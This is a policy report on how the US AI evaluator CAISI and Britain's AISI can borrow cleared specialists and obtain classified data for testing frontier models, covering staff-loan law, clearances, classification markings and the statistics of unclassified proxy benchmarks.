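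After the committee vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Obernolte was also drafting a larger package with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would combine CAISI's legal footing with limits on state AI laws, a much more contentious subject. In 2024 a House bill, also Obernolte's, and a Senate bill by Maria Cantwell and Todd Young would each have put the AI Safety Institute into law, but both lapsed when that Congress ended, even though they had cleared their committees. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

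## Lending cleared staff to the evaluator

An agency can lend CAISI a specialist under existing federal law, which provides several ways to do it, each with its own rules about money and what the specialist may do. A CAISI manager who wants a weapons chemist for a year has to define the job, choose a legal route, settle who pays, get the chemist cleared, decide who will direct the work, and plan for the chemist's return. Getting a new clearance takes longest, so the manager should work out early whether the job needs one.

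### Defining the post

The obvious subjects for the first posts are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Commerce Department named these as CAISI's focus in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. Agencies don't commit any staff time by joining TRAINS, so CAISI still has to ask for particular people.

CAISI should ask for someone who can do a specific task, such as checking the marking scheme of a chemistry test and picking out the mistakes that would make a real weapons programme fail. The agency can then tell whether it has such a person and roughly how long the work will take. If CAISI asks only for "an adviser on chemical threats", the agency will probably send whoever it can spare.

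The job description should also set the clearance level, because asking for Top Secret when Secret would do can add months. The two sides need to agree on what the specialist may tell uncleared colleagues.

Some agencies may not know whom they could offer. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how to bring AI experts into government during a crisis, recommends that each agency list its staff with AI security skills, along with their clearances and any expertise that spans fields, such as AI and biology. CAISI could then ask for people by name. Much of the study's survey of hiring law also applies to staff loans outside a crisis.

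### Choosing the legal route

Federal agencies usually lend staff through a detail, a temporary assignment to another job. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, notes that employees keep their old posts during a detail. The home agency therefore has to leave the post empty or find temporary cover.

Under 5 U.S.C. 3341, a department can detail staff (assign them temporarily) only within that department. This would let an export-control officer move to CAISI from elsewhere in the Commerce Department, but it doesn't cover employees of the NSA or the Energy Department. Those agencies would normally lend staff under the Economy Act of 1932 (31 U.S.C. 1535), which lets one agency work for another under a written agreement, with reimbursement.

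CAISI can use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) to borrow people from outside the federal government. They can come from universities, state governments, non-profits and federally funded research centres, but not from companies. As LawAI explains, the person must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days. An assignment can last two years, with one extension of up to two more. The paperwork typically takes three to six months, and sometimes a year. The process is quicker with an organisation that has done this before, because one agency's finding that the organisation is eligible is permanent and may apply across the government.

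The two sides can split an IPA salary however they like. A university may go on paying all of it, or a foundation may give the university the money. Either arrangement would help an evaluator with a small budget, though CAISI should probably be wary of foundation money from donors with a stake in AI policy.

National-laboratory scientists have some of the most relevant knowledge, but most work for the contractor that runs their laboratory, not the government. CAISI can pay the Energy Department to have a laboratory do a piece of work, while the scientist remains a contractor. It can also bring the scientist in under the IPA, since the laboratories count as federally funded research centres.

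The choice affects what the scientist may do, because contractors may not perform "inherently governmental" work, which means exercising discretion or making value judgments on the government's behalf. They may gather information and give advice. A laboratory chemist on contract could therefore write questions, run the test, mark the answers and recommend a conclusion, but a federal official would have to decide whether to tell the developer that its model is dangerous.

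That decision has to involve independent judgment. The White House budget office requires agencies to keep enough expertise to judge a contractor's work and come up with alternatives. This is difficult for CAISI, which would borrow the chemist because nobody on its staff knows as much about the subject. A second opinion from another laboratory would help.

A scientist who comes under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) has more freedom than a contractor. They can lead a project, set its timetable and assign work, though they can't carry out a federal employee's annual appraisal. The IPA therefore suits someone who will run the chemistry tests for a year, while a contract is better for a one-off review.

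| Route | Whom CAISI can borrow | Who pays | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail within a department (5 U.S.C. 3341) | Other Commerce staff | Usually the borrowing unit, if the two have separate budgets | Doesn't reach other departments |
| Detail between agencies (Economy Act) | Federal employees elsewhere | CAISI | Needs a written agreement and reimbursement |
| IPA assignment | Staff of universities, states, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Negotiable | Two years, with one extension |
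| Laboratory work under contract | National-laboratory scientists | CAISI, through the Energy Department | Can advise but not decide |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including AI-company staff | CAISI, or the person's employer if they waive government pay | Can't do the regular staff's work |

### Why a free loan can be illegal

Appropriations law often forbids security agencies from lending CAISI a specialist for free, even though most of them have far more money than CAISI.

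The leading decision is GAO's *Questions Concerning the Detailing of HHS Employees* (64 Comp. Gen. 370, 1985). It began with a complaint from a federal employees' union. The Department of Health and Human Services had cut back the regional offices of an anti-poverty programme and lent out 78 of their staff, 63 within the department and 15 to other agencies. The programme kept paying them, at a cost of $1.776 million, although many were doing unrelated work.

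GAO had previously allowed such loans because it considered all agencies branches of one government. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, now rejected that reasoning. Under 31 U.S.C. 1301(a), an agency may spend its money only on the purposes for which Congress provided it, and a lender breaks that rule when it pays someone to do another agency's work that is unrelated to its own. The borrower also unlawfully enlarges its budget by getting labour that Congress never gave it money for. GAO was also concerned that free loans could help agencies get around limits on staff numbers. It let the 78 loans stand because they were already two years old, and applied the new rule only to later ones.

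The decision left two exceptions that could help CAISI. An agency may lend staff without reimbursement if the work is related to what the agency ordinarily does and helps it carry out something Congress funds it to do. It may also lend staff briefly if the borrower has no practical alternative and the loan involves few people and minimal cost.

The first exception requires the loan to help the lender with its own job, for instance by saving it from doing the same work; a shared interest isn't enough. GAO's *B-230960* (1988) allowed the Treasury to lend staff to a committee for free because Congress had given the Treasury a role in the same project and the loan might reduce its workload there. But GAO's *Nonreimbursable Transfer of Administrative Law Judges* (1986) barred the Labor Department from borrowing 15 to 20 judges from the National Labor Relations Board without paying.

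By that standard, an NSA analyst who helps CAISI design cyber tests looks like a good candidate for a free loan. The June 2026 order requires the NSA to benchmark the same capabilities, so the agency could reuse the tests. The NNSA could argue that testing models for nuclear risk is part of its nonproliferation work, though this was easier to argue when NSM-25 explicitly gave the Energy Department that task. A virologist from the NIH would be harder to justify, because Congress funds the NIH mainly for health research. Agency lawyers could reasonably disagree about any of these cases.

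The exception for small loans of staff suits a reviewer who comes for a few months. *Non-Reimbursable Detail Agreements*, older advice from Commerce Department lawyers, says such loans should last no more than a year and be authorised for at most 120 days at a time.

Congress can also write exceptions into law. According to GAO, the law lets the State Department lend staff without reimbursement for up to a year, and lets it have up to 15 people at a time on such loans for up to two years. If Congress puts CAISI into law, a similar clause for loans to CAISI would remove most of the doubt.

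Otherwise CAISI has to pay, and someone has to bill it. GAO's *Reimbursable Interagency Details* describes an Energy Department employee who spent 15 months at the Small Business Administration from June 1995, under an agreement that provided for reimbursement. Almost four years after the detail began, the Small Business Administration still hadn't received an invoice. GAO warned that details without reimbursement would generally break the 1985 rule. The agreement with CAISI should therefore name the person who will send the invoices and specify how often.

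### Getting people cleared

A specialist from the NSA will already have a clearance, but the agency responsible for the new post has to accept it. Agencies are supposed to recognise each other's clearances, a practice called reciprocity. LawAI reports that employees may still wait weeks or months because agencies interpret the standards differently, for example on past drug use. One expert told LawAI that this can happen even when the existing clearance is higher than the new job requires. Another said contractors can have even more trouble. The Energy Department also has its own clearances for nuclear-weapons information.

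LawAI estimates that a new Secret clearance usually takes several months, and that a new Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information" (intelligence material with extra controls) takes at least six months and often a year or more. A first Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency more than $5,000. The time estimates date from late 2025, and waits change with the backlog, so CAISI should get a current figure from its security office before setting a start date.

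An interim clearance can save several months. It lets someone start work after a first review while investigators finish the full check. But some agencies rarely grant interim clearances, and others restrict the holders so heavily that they can't do much.

CAISI also needs clearances for some of its own staff. If none of its engineers can read classified comments, a visiting specialist has nobody to discuss them with, and CAISI loses the knowledge when the specialist leaves. CAISI could start the clearance process as soon as it hires an engineer, without waiting for a specific secret project. LawAI recommends the same for crisis work, because nobody can predict which documents an emergency will require. Hiring people who recently left cleared jobs would also help, since someone needs a new clearance once their access has been inactive for more than 24 months.

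Past drug use keeps some good candidates from ever getting a security clearance and discourages others from applying, which matters for an evaluator that recruits from technology companies. LawAI suggests that agencies consider fewer years of past drug use, or grant more waivers to people with critical skills who pose little risk.

Foreign nationals aren't eligible for US clearances, though the government can sometimes give them limited access by other means. Immigrants make up a large share of the top AI talent in the United States, so this is a serious loss for classified testing. CAISI can reduce the loss by separating the testing software from the classified questions. An engineer without a clearance can build and debug the software on harmless questions, and a cleared colleague can then run it on the classified ones.

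### What eight specialists would cost

Suppose CAISI borrows eight specialists for a year and reimburses their employers $250,000 per specialist for pay, benefits and overheads. The total would be $2 million, a fifth of CAISI's $10 million budget.

Suppose also that four of them have the right clearance and wait two months for CAISI's side to accept it. The other four need new Top Secret clearances, which take six months to a year. The first four would do 40 person-months of classified work, and the other four would do 0 to 24. CAISI would pay for 96 person-months and get 40 to 64 person-months of classified work.

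Each of those months would cost between $31,000 and $50,000, compared with about $21,000 if everyone could start on the first day. The delay would cost far more than the four new clearances, which would be perhaps $20,000 in total.

People waiting for a clearance can still do useful unclassified work, which may be most of the job on some projects. If CAISI wants lent staff mainly for classified work, it should begin with the four who are already cleared and start paying for the others once they are cleared. Longer loans also help, because each person waits only once. On the same assumptions, staff on two-year loans would spend 71 to 83 per cent of their paid time on classified work, compared with 42 to 67 per cent on one-year loans.

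### Who gives the instructions

An NSA analyst at CAISI knows that NSA managers will decide their next promotion, so they may hesitate to say that an NSA test is badly designed. They may also feel they should tell the NSA about a company's unreleased model, especially since the agency wants these models for its own work. Developers will probably worry about this too.

A written agreement can deal with some of these problems. It should put CAISI in charge of the analyst's daily work and require results to go to the NSA only through a channel both sides have approved. If the two bodies disagree about a finding, a third party should settle it. CAISI should also assess the analyst's work in writing, and the NSA should agree to use that assessment in promotion decisions. The analyst would still have to follow the NSA's rules on classified material, so CAISI can never have complete control.

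The agreement also has to specify who is in charge at CAISI, which is hard while it has only an acting director and the White House plans to take some of its senior officials. Critics told the Associated Press that this closeness to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. An agency that lends an analyst may reasonably want to know who will be giving the orders in six months, so the agreement should name a post and a deputy, and set out what happens if the arrangement changes.

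### Getting agencies to lend, and specialists to go

Agencies have long been reluctant to lend staff. GAO records that during the hearings that led to the Economy Act, a budget official told Congress that unpaid loans made departments "loath to perform services for other departments" because they feared their own work would suffer. Congress responded in part by providing for reimbursement.

Paying the agency for a specialist's time helps less when it can't hire a replacement and has to do less for a year. It might be more willing to lend someone for two days a week, or for three months timed to a new model's arrival. The agency also benefits from the loan, because the specialist returns knowing how to get the best performance out of a frontier model.

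Specialists take a risk as well. While away, they miss chances to impress the managers who promote them, and they may return to find their most interesting work has gone to someone else. The US intelligence agencies' joint-duty programme partly addresses this by normally requiring experience outside one's own agency for senior jobs. If the Director of National Intelligence counted a year at CAISI towards that requirement, ambitious officers would have a reason to volunteer. The home agency should also promise suitable work on return, since a legal right to the old post offers little protection if the duties have changed.

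The best evidence that a loan worked would be that CAISI can point to tests the specialist changed or results they helped to interpret, and that the agency is willing to send a successor.

### Loans and vetting in Britain

British civil servants usually move between departments on loan, while people from outside organisations, such as universities, come on secondment. The borrower normally pays. AISI belongs to a government department, so it can take a Dstl chemist on loan and an academic biologist on secondment.

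Developed vetting, the British clearance for regular access to Top Secret material, involves a long personal interview and a close look at the person's finances. It usually takes months, and backlogs have made waiting times unpredictable in recent years, so AISI, like CAISI, has to start early and check the current wait. Britain is more flexible about nationality. A foreign citizen who has lived in the country long enough can sometimes get a clearance, although some posts are open only to British citizens.

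AISI speaks publicly about its partnerships with the NCSC and Dstl but says little about how many of its staff come from security agencies. The clearest example of someone who does is its interim director, Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In Transformer's view, AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does. This is probably partly because some of AISI's staff already know their counterparts in other agencies. But AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so it depends less on any one person.

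### Borrowing from AI companies

AI companies employ many of the people who best understand frontier models, and CAISI has already hired from these companies. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Borrowing someone who plans to return to a company is harder than hiring someone outright.

Such people often hold shares or options whose value could depend on an evaluation. LawAI notes that few would want to sell them for a short government job, and that restrictions on later work can last long after the job ends. Designating such people as "special government employees", who may serve for up to 130 days a year, relaxes some of the conflict-of-interest rules and can let their employers keep paying them. Many of the rules for individual employees don't apply to contractors, but agencies must still ensure that the contracting company gains no unfair advantage.

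LawAI also suggests ethical walls, which keep a person away from certain information and decisions. These may work less well at a model evaluator than elsewhere in government, because a few companies make most of the models that CAISI wants to test. Someone from OpenAI shouldn't judge OpenAI's next model or see Anthropic's. Borrowed company staff could more safely build testing tools, or help interpret results after CAISI has removed the developer's name and any trade secrets.

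Under the hiring rules, people from companies can take expert or consultant appointments, but not to do work that an agency's regular employees do. That excludes testing models, which is what CAISI's regular employees do. Some of the government's special hiring powers, known as Schedule A, don't have this restriction, but the government then has to pay the whole salary at its own rates.

### The reserve of outside experts

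NSPM-11 includes a plan for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the reserve would consist of "top non-governmental experts". CAISI could benefit a great deal if the members received clearances in advance.

LawAI had proposed something similar seven months earlier. Its reserve would recruit experts from companies, universities and research centres, clear them in advance, and train them together perhaps twice a year. They would keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them up. The long wait for a clearance would then happen before a crisis, when it would do less harm. But LawAI designed the reserve for days or weeks of crisis work, and CAISI also needs people who can stay for a year.

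The memorandum says much less about how its version would work. It gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, so OPM could meet the deadline without recruiting anyone. OPM must coordinate with the Homeland Security Secretary and consult several other officials, but the Commerce Secretary isn't among them, so CAISI has no guaranteed say in which skills the reserve recruits for. The Homeland Security role could also deter recruits, since several researchers at leading AI companies told LawAI they would be less likely to join a programme sponsored by that department.

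OPM doesn't appear to have announced a launch. Nine days after the deadline, its director, Scott Kupor, discussed outside audits and the government checking companies' safety claims itself in a television interview, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Those checks would need the kind of people the reserve is supposed to supply.

OPM also has a recruitment scheme, the US Tech Force, which planned to start its first regular group by September 2026. LawAI's *US Tech Force* describes it as aimed particularly at people early in their careers. The scheme might give CAISI more engineers, but it's unlikely to produce many with experience of weapons programmes or foreign hacking units. CAISI still has to borrow those specialists from the agencies and negotiate each loan individually.

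## Sharing classified and sensitive data

A chemist on loan from a national laboratory leaves CAISI after a year or two, but the laboratory's questions and marking key could stay. The laboratory first needs a legal basis for releasing them.

### What an evaluator would ask for

| Material | What an evaluator would do with it | Usual status |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessments | Choose which attackers and scenarios to test for | Usually classified, because they rest on intelligence |
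| Incident records | Build tasks that resemble real attacks and failed plots | Mixed: a victim's report is often only sensitive, but evidence of who did it is often classified |
| Expert-written questions and marking keys | Put the same test to every new model | Questions are often unclassified, keys less often |
| Reference answers | Check whether a model's answer would work | Unclassified if they come from published science, classified if they come from weapons work |
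| Records of past weapons programmes | Find out where real builders got stuck | Often still classified on technical points, though governments have released some of the history |

"Sensitive" material is unclassified information that the government still restricts, such as a company's confidential report of a break-in. Marking keys need more protection than questions because a key gives the right answer and often the reason other answers fail.

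An evaluator rarely needs a whole report. For example, a report on a failed plot may be secret because it names an informant, while the evaluator only wants to know what went wrong in the laboratory. An agency is more likely to share that one point than the full report.

### The American rules

Presidents have set most American classification rules by executive order since 1940. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) explains that the president's control over such information comes primarily from the Constitution and doesn't depend on a grant from Congress. A president could therefore give CAISI access to many classified files without new legislation, and a later president could withdraw that access.

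The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the main rules for classifying information. Officials may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, and if they can identify or describe the damage its disclosure would do. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as intelligence sources, weaknesses in important systems, or the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

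A virologist at the NIH can usually write unclassified questions from published papers. The same question might be classified if she chose it because a secret file showed that a foreign programme had failed at the step it covers. Leaked weapons documents also stay classified, so CAISI can't treat them as public when it writes a test, even though a model may have learned from them on the internet.

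Officials normally have to set a declassification date within 25 years, but key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for longer. The general history of an old programme may therefore be public while the technical details an evaluator wants are still classified.

To read a classified file, a person needs a clearance, a need-to-know and a signed non-disclosure agreement. Some of these agreements require signers to submit their later writing for review before publication, which may deter researchers who want to publish. The need-to-know should be easier to show if CAISI's request names the test and explains how the file would change that test.

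Originator control can still block access for someone who meets all three conditions. By default, an agency that holds another agency's classified report may pass it to a third agency without asking. The Energy Department could therefore give CAISI's cleared staff an NSA report, unless the NSA had marked the report as needing its consent. Intelligence agencies mark such reports ORCON, short for "originator controlled". According to *ICPG 710.1*, guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the marking lets the originator know about, supervise and control where the information goes.

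A stricter rule applies to documents from before the order took effect in 2010. An agency that received one can't pass it on without the originator's consent, whether or not the document is marked. This affects most records of Cold War weapons programmes, so CAISI should ask the agency that wrote them.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is easier to get than classified material. The label covers sensitive material protected by a law, regulation or government-wide policy, including many company reports and details of essential infrastructure. Nobody needs a clearance to read it, and agencies can generally share it for any lawful government purpose. But an agency can restrict it to federal employees, which would exclude the contractors and university experts CAISI borrows.

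US export controls treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, though permanent residents are exempt. The rules mostly don't cover published information, so a Canadian engineer at CAISI could work on textbook questions but might need a licence to see unpublished details of a production process. CAISI can get advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues many of these licences and is also part of the Commerce Department.

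Intelligence agencies follow procedures, approved by the Attorney General, that restrict what they keep and share about "US persons", a term that includes American companies as well as citizens and permanent residents. A report on a hacking campaign will usually refer to "a US company" instead of naming it. The missing name matters little to test designers, who want to copy the attack, but it matters more if the company is an AI developer whose model the hackers used.

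### The British rules

The UK's *Official Secrets Act 1989* punishes only unauthorised disclosure, though people often cite it as a reason not to share. Civil servants have lawful authority to disclose information in accordance with their official duty. AISI's staff are civil servants too, so a GCHQ officer who gives them a report as part of the job commits no offence.

The Act matters more once information has been shared. Members of the intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose any intelligence information without authority, even if it does no harm. Other civil servants and contractors commit one only if the disclosure is damaging. Disclosing material counts as damaging if it belongs to a class whose disclosure would probably cause damage. A minister can put an AISI engineer under the stricter rule by serving a written notice, which lasts five years and is renewable. That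 might reassure GCHQ, but some engineers would rather not work under the stricter rule. An outside academic who receives a secret in confidence can also commit an offence by making a damaging disclosure.

Whether an intelligence service may share information depends mostly on its legal functions. Section 19 of the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* sets up a disclosure gateway, a legal route for passing on information despite duties of confidence. Under it, anyone may give information to MI5 (the domestic Security Service), the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, the foreign one) or GCHQ for any of their functions. HMRC's *Information Disclosure Guide*, a manual for British tax officials, requires the service to give only a basic explanation of why it wants the information. AISI could use the same route to give the services what it learns from companies.

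The law restricts what the services may disclose more tightly than what they may receive, and the limits differ by service. All three may disclose information to carry out their own functions or for criminal proceedings. MI5 and SIS may also disclose it to prevent or detect serious crime, and SIS may do so in the interests of national security generally. GCHQ has neither of these extra grounds, so it has to connect any help for AISI to one of its own functions.

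GCHQ should have little difficulty finding a legal basis for sharing data for cyber tests, because its functions under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 include advising the government, and the public where it sees fit, on protecting information. Intelligence about a foreign chemical programme doesn't fit that function, but it could fall under GCHQ's function of providing information derived from communications in the interests of national security. GCHQ's lawyers could probably approve most AISI requests that state a clear purpose. They would have to be more careful with personal data and intercepted messages, because the legal gateway for sharing doesn't override data-protection law or most of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

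The gateway doesn't cover Dstl or the rest of the Ministry of Defence, because the 2008 Act defines the intelligence services as only MI5, SIS and GCHQ. A Dstl chemist who shares material with AISI relies on the ministry's ordinary powers, and the Official Secrets Act still protects the material.

### Legal bars and habitual refusals

*Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels*, an April 2006 note by an NSA policy official that The Intercept published in 2018, describes an effort to share more counterterrorism reports without the ORCON marking. According to the note, dissemination had risen by 75 percent. The NSA seems to have achieved this by changing its own practice, so the law hadn't required all of the earlier restrictions. The figure is the agency's own and measures how widely the reports were distributed, not whether they were useful. Counterterrorism officials were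 also under unusual pressure to share at the time. Still, when an agency says it can't share data, an evaluator has good reason to ask which rule applies.

The written rules favour sharing more than agencies' reputations suggest. The White House order requires agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the three conditions. Officials in significant doubt about whether to classify something shouldn't do so, and if they are unsure of the level, they should choose the lower one. They must also mark which parts of a document are unclassified, so CAISI can ask for just those paragraphs. ODNI's *ICD 710* treats the standard markings as a way to share information as well as protect it.

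Some refusals do rest on law. An agency can't give a classified file to an uncleared engineer just because it would be useful. Agency heads can make exceptions in an emergency that threatens lives or the homeland, but a routine model test wouldn't qualify. No one may forward an ORCON report without the originator's consent, and a separate statute governs Restricted Data.

Law and habit are hardest to tell apart in need-to-know decisions. Need-to-know is a legal condition, but a person has to judge whether CAISI meets it, and that person has more to fear from a leak than from an unhelpful refusal. Nobody is likely to discipline an analyst because a chemistry test was worse than it could have been. CAISI should therefore ask for refusals in writing, with the rule and the name of someone who could reverse the decision. CAISI can then deal with the obstacle if it is a missing clearance, and a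 senior official at the agency may be willing to overrule an analyst who is merely being cautious.

Cleared staff can also formally challenge a classification they believe is wrong, even if another agency made it, and can appeal to an interagency panel, on which Commerce has no seat. They can only challenge the classification of information they already hold, so this doesn't help CAISI get files it has never seen. A challenge might also annoy an agency whose help CAISI needs, so it is best kept for markings that seriously hinder CAISI's work.

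The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) makes the heads of civilian agencies accountable for protecting classified material on their agencies' systems, so a Commerce Secretary might reasonably decide that holding a few weapons files isn't worth the trouble. The same memorandum called for a report by 10 September on cloud computing at the Secret and Top Secret levels for civilian agencies, with Commerce taking part. If that leads to a working service, CAISI could rent secure computing instead of building its own.

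### Making secret material usable

An agency can often help without sharing the original document. The simplest way is to write a releasable summary, which has a lower classification because it leaves out whatever made the original secret. In an earlier directive, the Director of Central Intelligence, who then oversaw the US intelligence agencies, told originators to "write for the consumer". The current order requires officials, whenever practicable, to put a small amount of secret material in a classified addendum or to prepare a version at the lowest possible classification.

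Suppose a secret report describes how an informant watched a group abandon a project because its members couldn't keep their equipment working. The summary might say only that small groups have had more trouble with equipment than with finding instructions. CAISI could then give more weight to troubleshooting tasks. But it wouldn't know how many groups the statement covers or how reliable the informant was. The analyst writing the summary may also leave out a detail that an AI engineer would find important. A cleared CAISI engineer can help by reading the original and commenting on the draft.

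Expert review of CAISI's own unclassified questions avoids the problem of moving documents. But specialists can mostly improve only the questions they are given. If nobody at CAISI thought to ask about an obstacle, the reviewer may be unable to suggest it without revealing something secret. Reviewers also often can't explain their corrections, and may only write "drop" next to a question, so CAISI's staff don't learn to write better ones.

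The agency can also run a secret test itself and return only a score, which protects the questions best. The NSA's cyber benchmark is likely to work roughly like this. But CAISI can't see which questions the model got right, or tell a weak model from a badly run test. A score of 40% might mean that the model is weak in the subject, or that the agency's software cut off its answers halfway through. To catch such mistakes, the agency could include twenty unclassified questions that CAISI has already used on the same model. If the agency's score on those twenty differs a lot from CAISI's, the test setup is probably faulty.

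In some cases even the result may be secret. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes "covered frontier model" as a classified designation, so CAISI's uncleared staff might never learn which models the NSA had designated.

### Proxy tests and how to validate them

A proxy test is an unclassified test that stands in for one that would need classified material. The evaluator owns it, can run it as often as it likes and can publish the results. But the proxy does not test for the classified knowledge directly, so the evaluator has to show that it measures something close enough to what the classified test would measure.

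The best-known public example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Amazon used the 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), which describes the set as a "proxy evaluation for hazardous knowledge". Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about a quarter of them right.

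*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that WMDP mainly measures what a model knows and doesn't show whether it can carry out a procedure. Amazon's results support this distinction in cybersecurity. Nova Premier did better than its predecessor on questions about theory but performed the same on practical hacking exercises. An evaluator with only the question scores might have concluded that it was better at hacking.

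It is also easy to read too much into small differences between models. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71% on the chemistry questions and the older Nova Premier scored 66%. With 408 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and the difference between them would have a margin of over 6 points if the samples were independent. Because both models answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question would give a more precise estimate of the difference.

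To validate a proxy, an agency runs it and the classified test on the same models and compares the scores. It should choose models near the capability level that would cause concern. If it uses only very weak and very strong models, almost any two tests will seem to agree, because the strong models will outscore the weak ones on both. It also has to repeat the comparison periodically, since public questions end up in training data and a new model may have memorized the answers.

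Suppose a model scores 70% on a proxy with 100 questions. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 9 points. Quadrupling the number of questions to 400 halves the margin to about 4.5 points.

Suppose also that officials consider a model dangerous if it would score more than 75% on the classified test. On the 100-question proxy, the model's range is 61% to 79%, so the evaluator can't tell whether it would exceed that threshold. On the 400-question proxy, the range is 65.5% to 74.5%, so the model seems to fall below the threshold, though only narrowly.

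But that range only describes how the model would do on more questions of the same kind, and the classified test has different questions, perhaps with more about the practical problems that made real weapons programmes fail. Suppose the agency has run earlier models through both tests and found that the scores agree on average, but classified scores vary around the proxy scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, beyond what chance would explain. With 400 questions, the sampling error of 2.3 points and this extra variation combine to √(2.3² + 5²), or about 5.5 points, so the margin is about 11 points.

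| Questions in the proxy | 95% margin on the proxy score | 95% margin when predicting the classified score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 points | 13.3 points |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 10.8 points |
| 1,600 | 2.2 points | 10.1 points |

A model that scores 70% on the 400-question proxy has nearly a one-in-five chance of scoring more than 75% on the classified test. The evaluator would have put that chance at one or two in a hundred based on the proxy's margin of error alone. If the model is unusually good at practical problems, it might score 78% on the classified test, which is high enough to fail. Adding another 1,200 proxy questions would hardly help, because most of the remaining error comes from the difference between the two tests.

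The proxy is still useful for deciding which models need the classified test. With these invented figures, a model that scores 66% on the 400-question proxy has about a 5% chance of being over the threshold. CAISI could send every model that scores 66% or more to the agency and clear the rest itself. The agency would test some harmless models, but far fewer than if it tested them all. If the agency had compared the two tests on only five or six models, the 5-point figure would be unreliable, and CAISI should use a lower cutoff.

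### When harmless items become secret together

Officials can classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that they don't reveal individually, and that connection meets the normal standard for classification. Lawyers call this classification by compilation.

A weapons specialist's list of the questions that matter can be sensitive even if each question is harmless. If the specialist picks twelve out of three hundred textbook chemistry questions, the selection shows where real programmes ran into trouble.

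CAISI can keep most of its work unclassified by keeping the list of selected questions separate from the full set. Its engineers would run all three hundred questions, and a cleared colleague would hold the list of twelve on a classified system and calculate the score on those twelve. CAISI should agree this arrangement with the agency before anyone writes comments on the questions. Otherwise, an engineer might end up with a classified document on an unclassified laptop.

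A log of a model's correct answers, with a specialist's notes on why each was impressive, may be more sensitive than the test itself. CAISI's staff may also come across an answer that looks as if it should be classified. Anyone without authority to classify information must protect it and promptly send it to an agency that has the authority and knows the subject. That agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A developer's early-access period under the June 2026 order could be over by then, so CAISI needs a faster arrangement with the agencies it deals with most.

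### Models that have seen classified data

Anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarises classified information has to carry its markings over to the new document. This rule is hard to apply to AI models. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data. The weights of a model trained on secret reports may therefore contain parts of those reports in a form that nobody can easily find or remove. The sensible course is to protect the weights at the level of the most secret training document, and to give access only to people allowed to read the training documents.

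Researchers are developing methods to remove dangerous knowledge from models, and the WMDP benchmark is partly a tool for this work. An agency would take a considerable risk if it relied on such a method to declassify a model, because people might still be able to recover the information.

Prompting a model with secret material is less of a problem than training on it, because prompting doesn't change the weights. If an analyst pastes a secret report into a model's input, the text remains in the prompt and may also appear in the answer, logs and saved conversations, so the computer and its storage need protection. A fresh copy of the model from elsewhere is unaffected. Evaluators should therefore put secret material in prompts where possible and train on it only when they have to, for example to build an automatic marker for a classified test, which they would then have to keep on a classified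 system.

### Sharing between allies

CAISI and AISI test many of the same companies' models, and each could save much work by using the other's test questions. They can freely exchange public methods, software and scoring rules. Sharing classified material also requires approval from whoever produced it, which is often neither CAISI nor AISI.

American agencies use the marking REL TO, followed by a list of countries, to show which foreign governments may have an intelligence report. ODNI's *ICPG 710.2/403.5* requires the originator's prior consent to release the report in any form to a country that isn't on the list. If the report is also marked ORCON, foreign recipients on the original distribution may not send it further without permission. GCHQ could therefore receive such a report from the NSA and be unable to show it to AISI. The easiest solution is for AISI to ask the NSA, through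 GCHQ, to include AISI in the original distribution.

British law also protects American material. Under the Official Secrets Act, the fact that another state provided material in confidence may be enough to show that disclosing it would be damaging. The limits on what MI5, SIS and GCHQ may disclose also apply to recipients abroad.

US agencies must protect a foreign government's information at least as well as that government requires, but they can use lighter rules than those for Confidential, the lowest US classification level, if these offer equivalent protection. People without a clearance may then read the information if they need to know it. For example, if AISI marked a set of questions at Britain's Official level and sent it to CAISI, CAISI's uncleared engineers might be able to work with it. The same engineers could be barred from using a similar set that an American agency had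 classified as Secret.

Clearances don't transfer automatically between countries. A British official with developed vetting needs the British government to confirm the clearance to the American government, and the American agency still decides whether to accept the person. Nationality can also be a problem, because an agency that released a report to Britain may not have intended it for a French engineer at AISI. The two countries' evaluation bodies could each name a few people, agree in advance on what they may see, and have them meet in a secure room in either country. They could also each run their own classified test on the same model and compare only the conclusions, although the agencies would have to approve even that.

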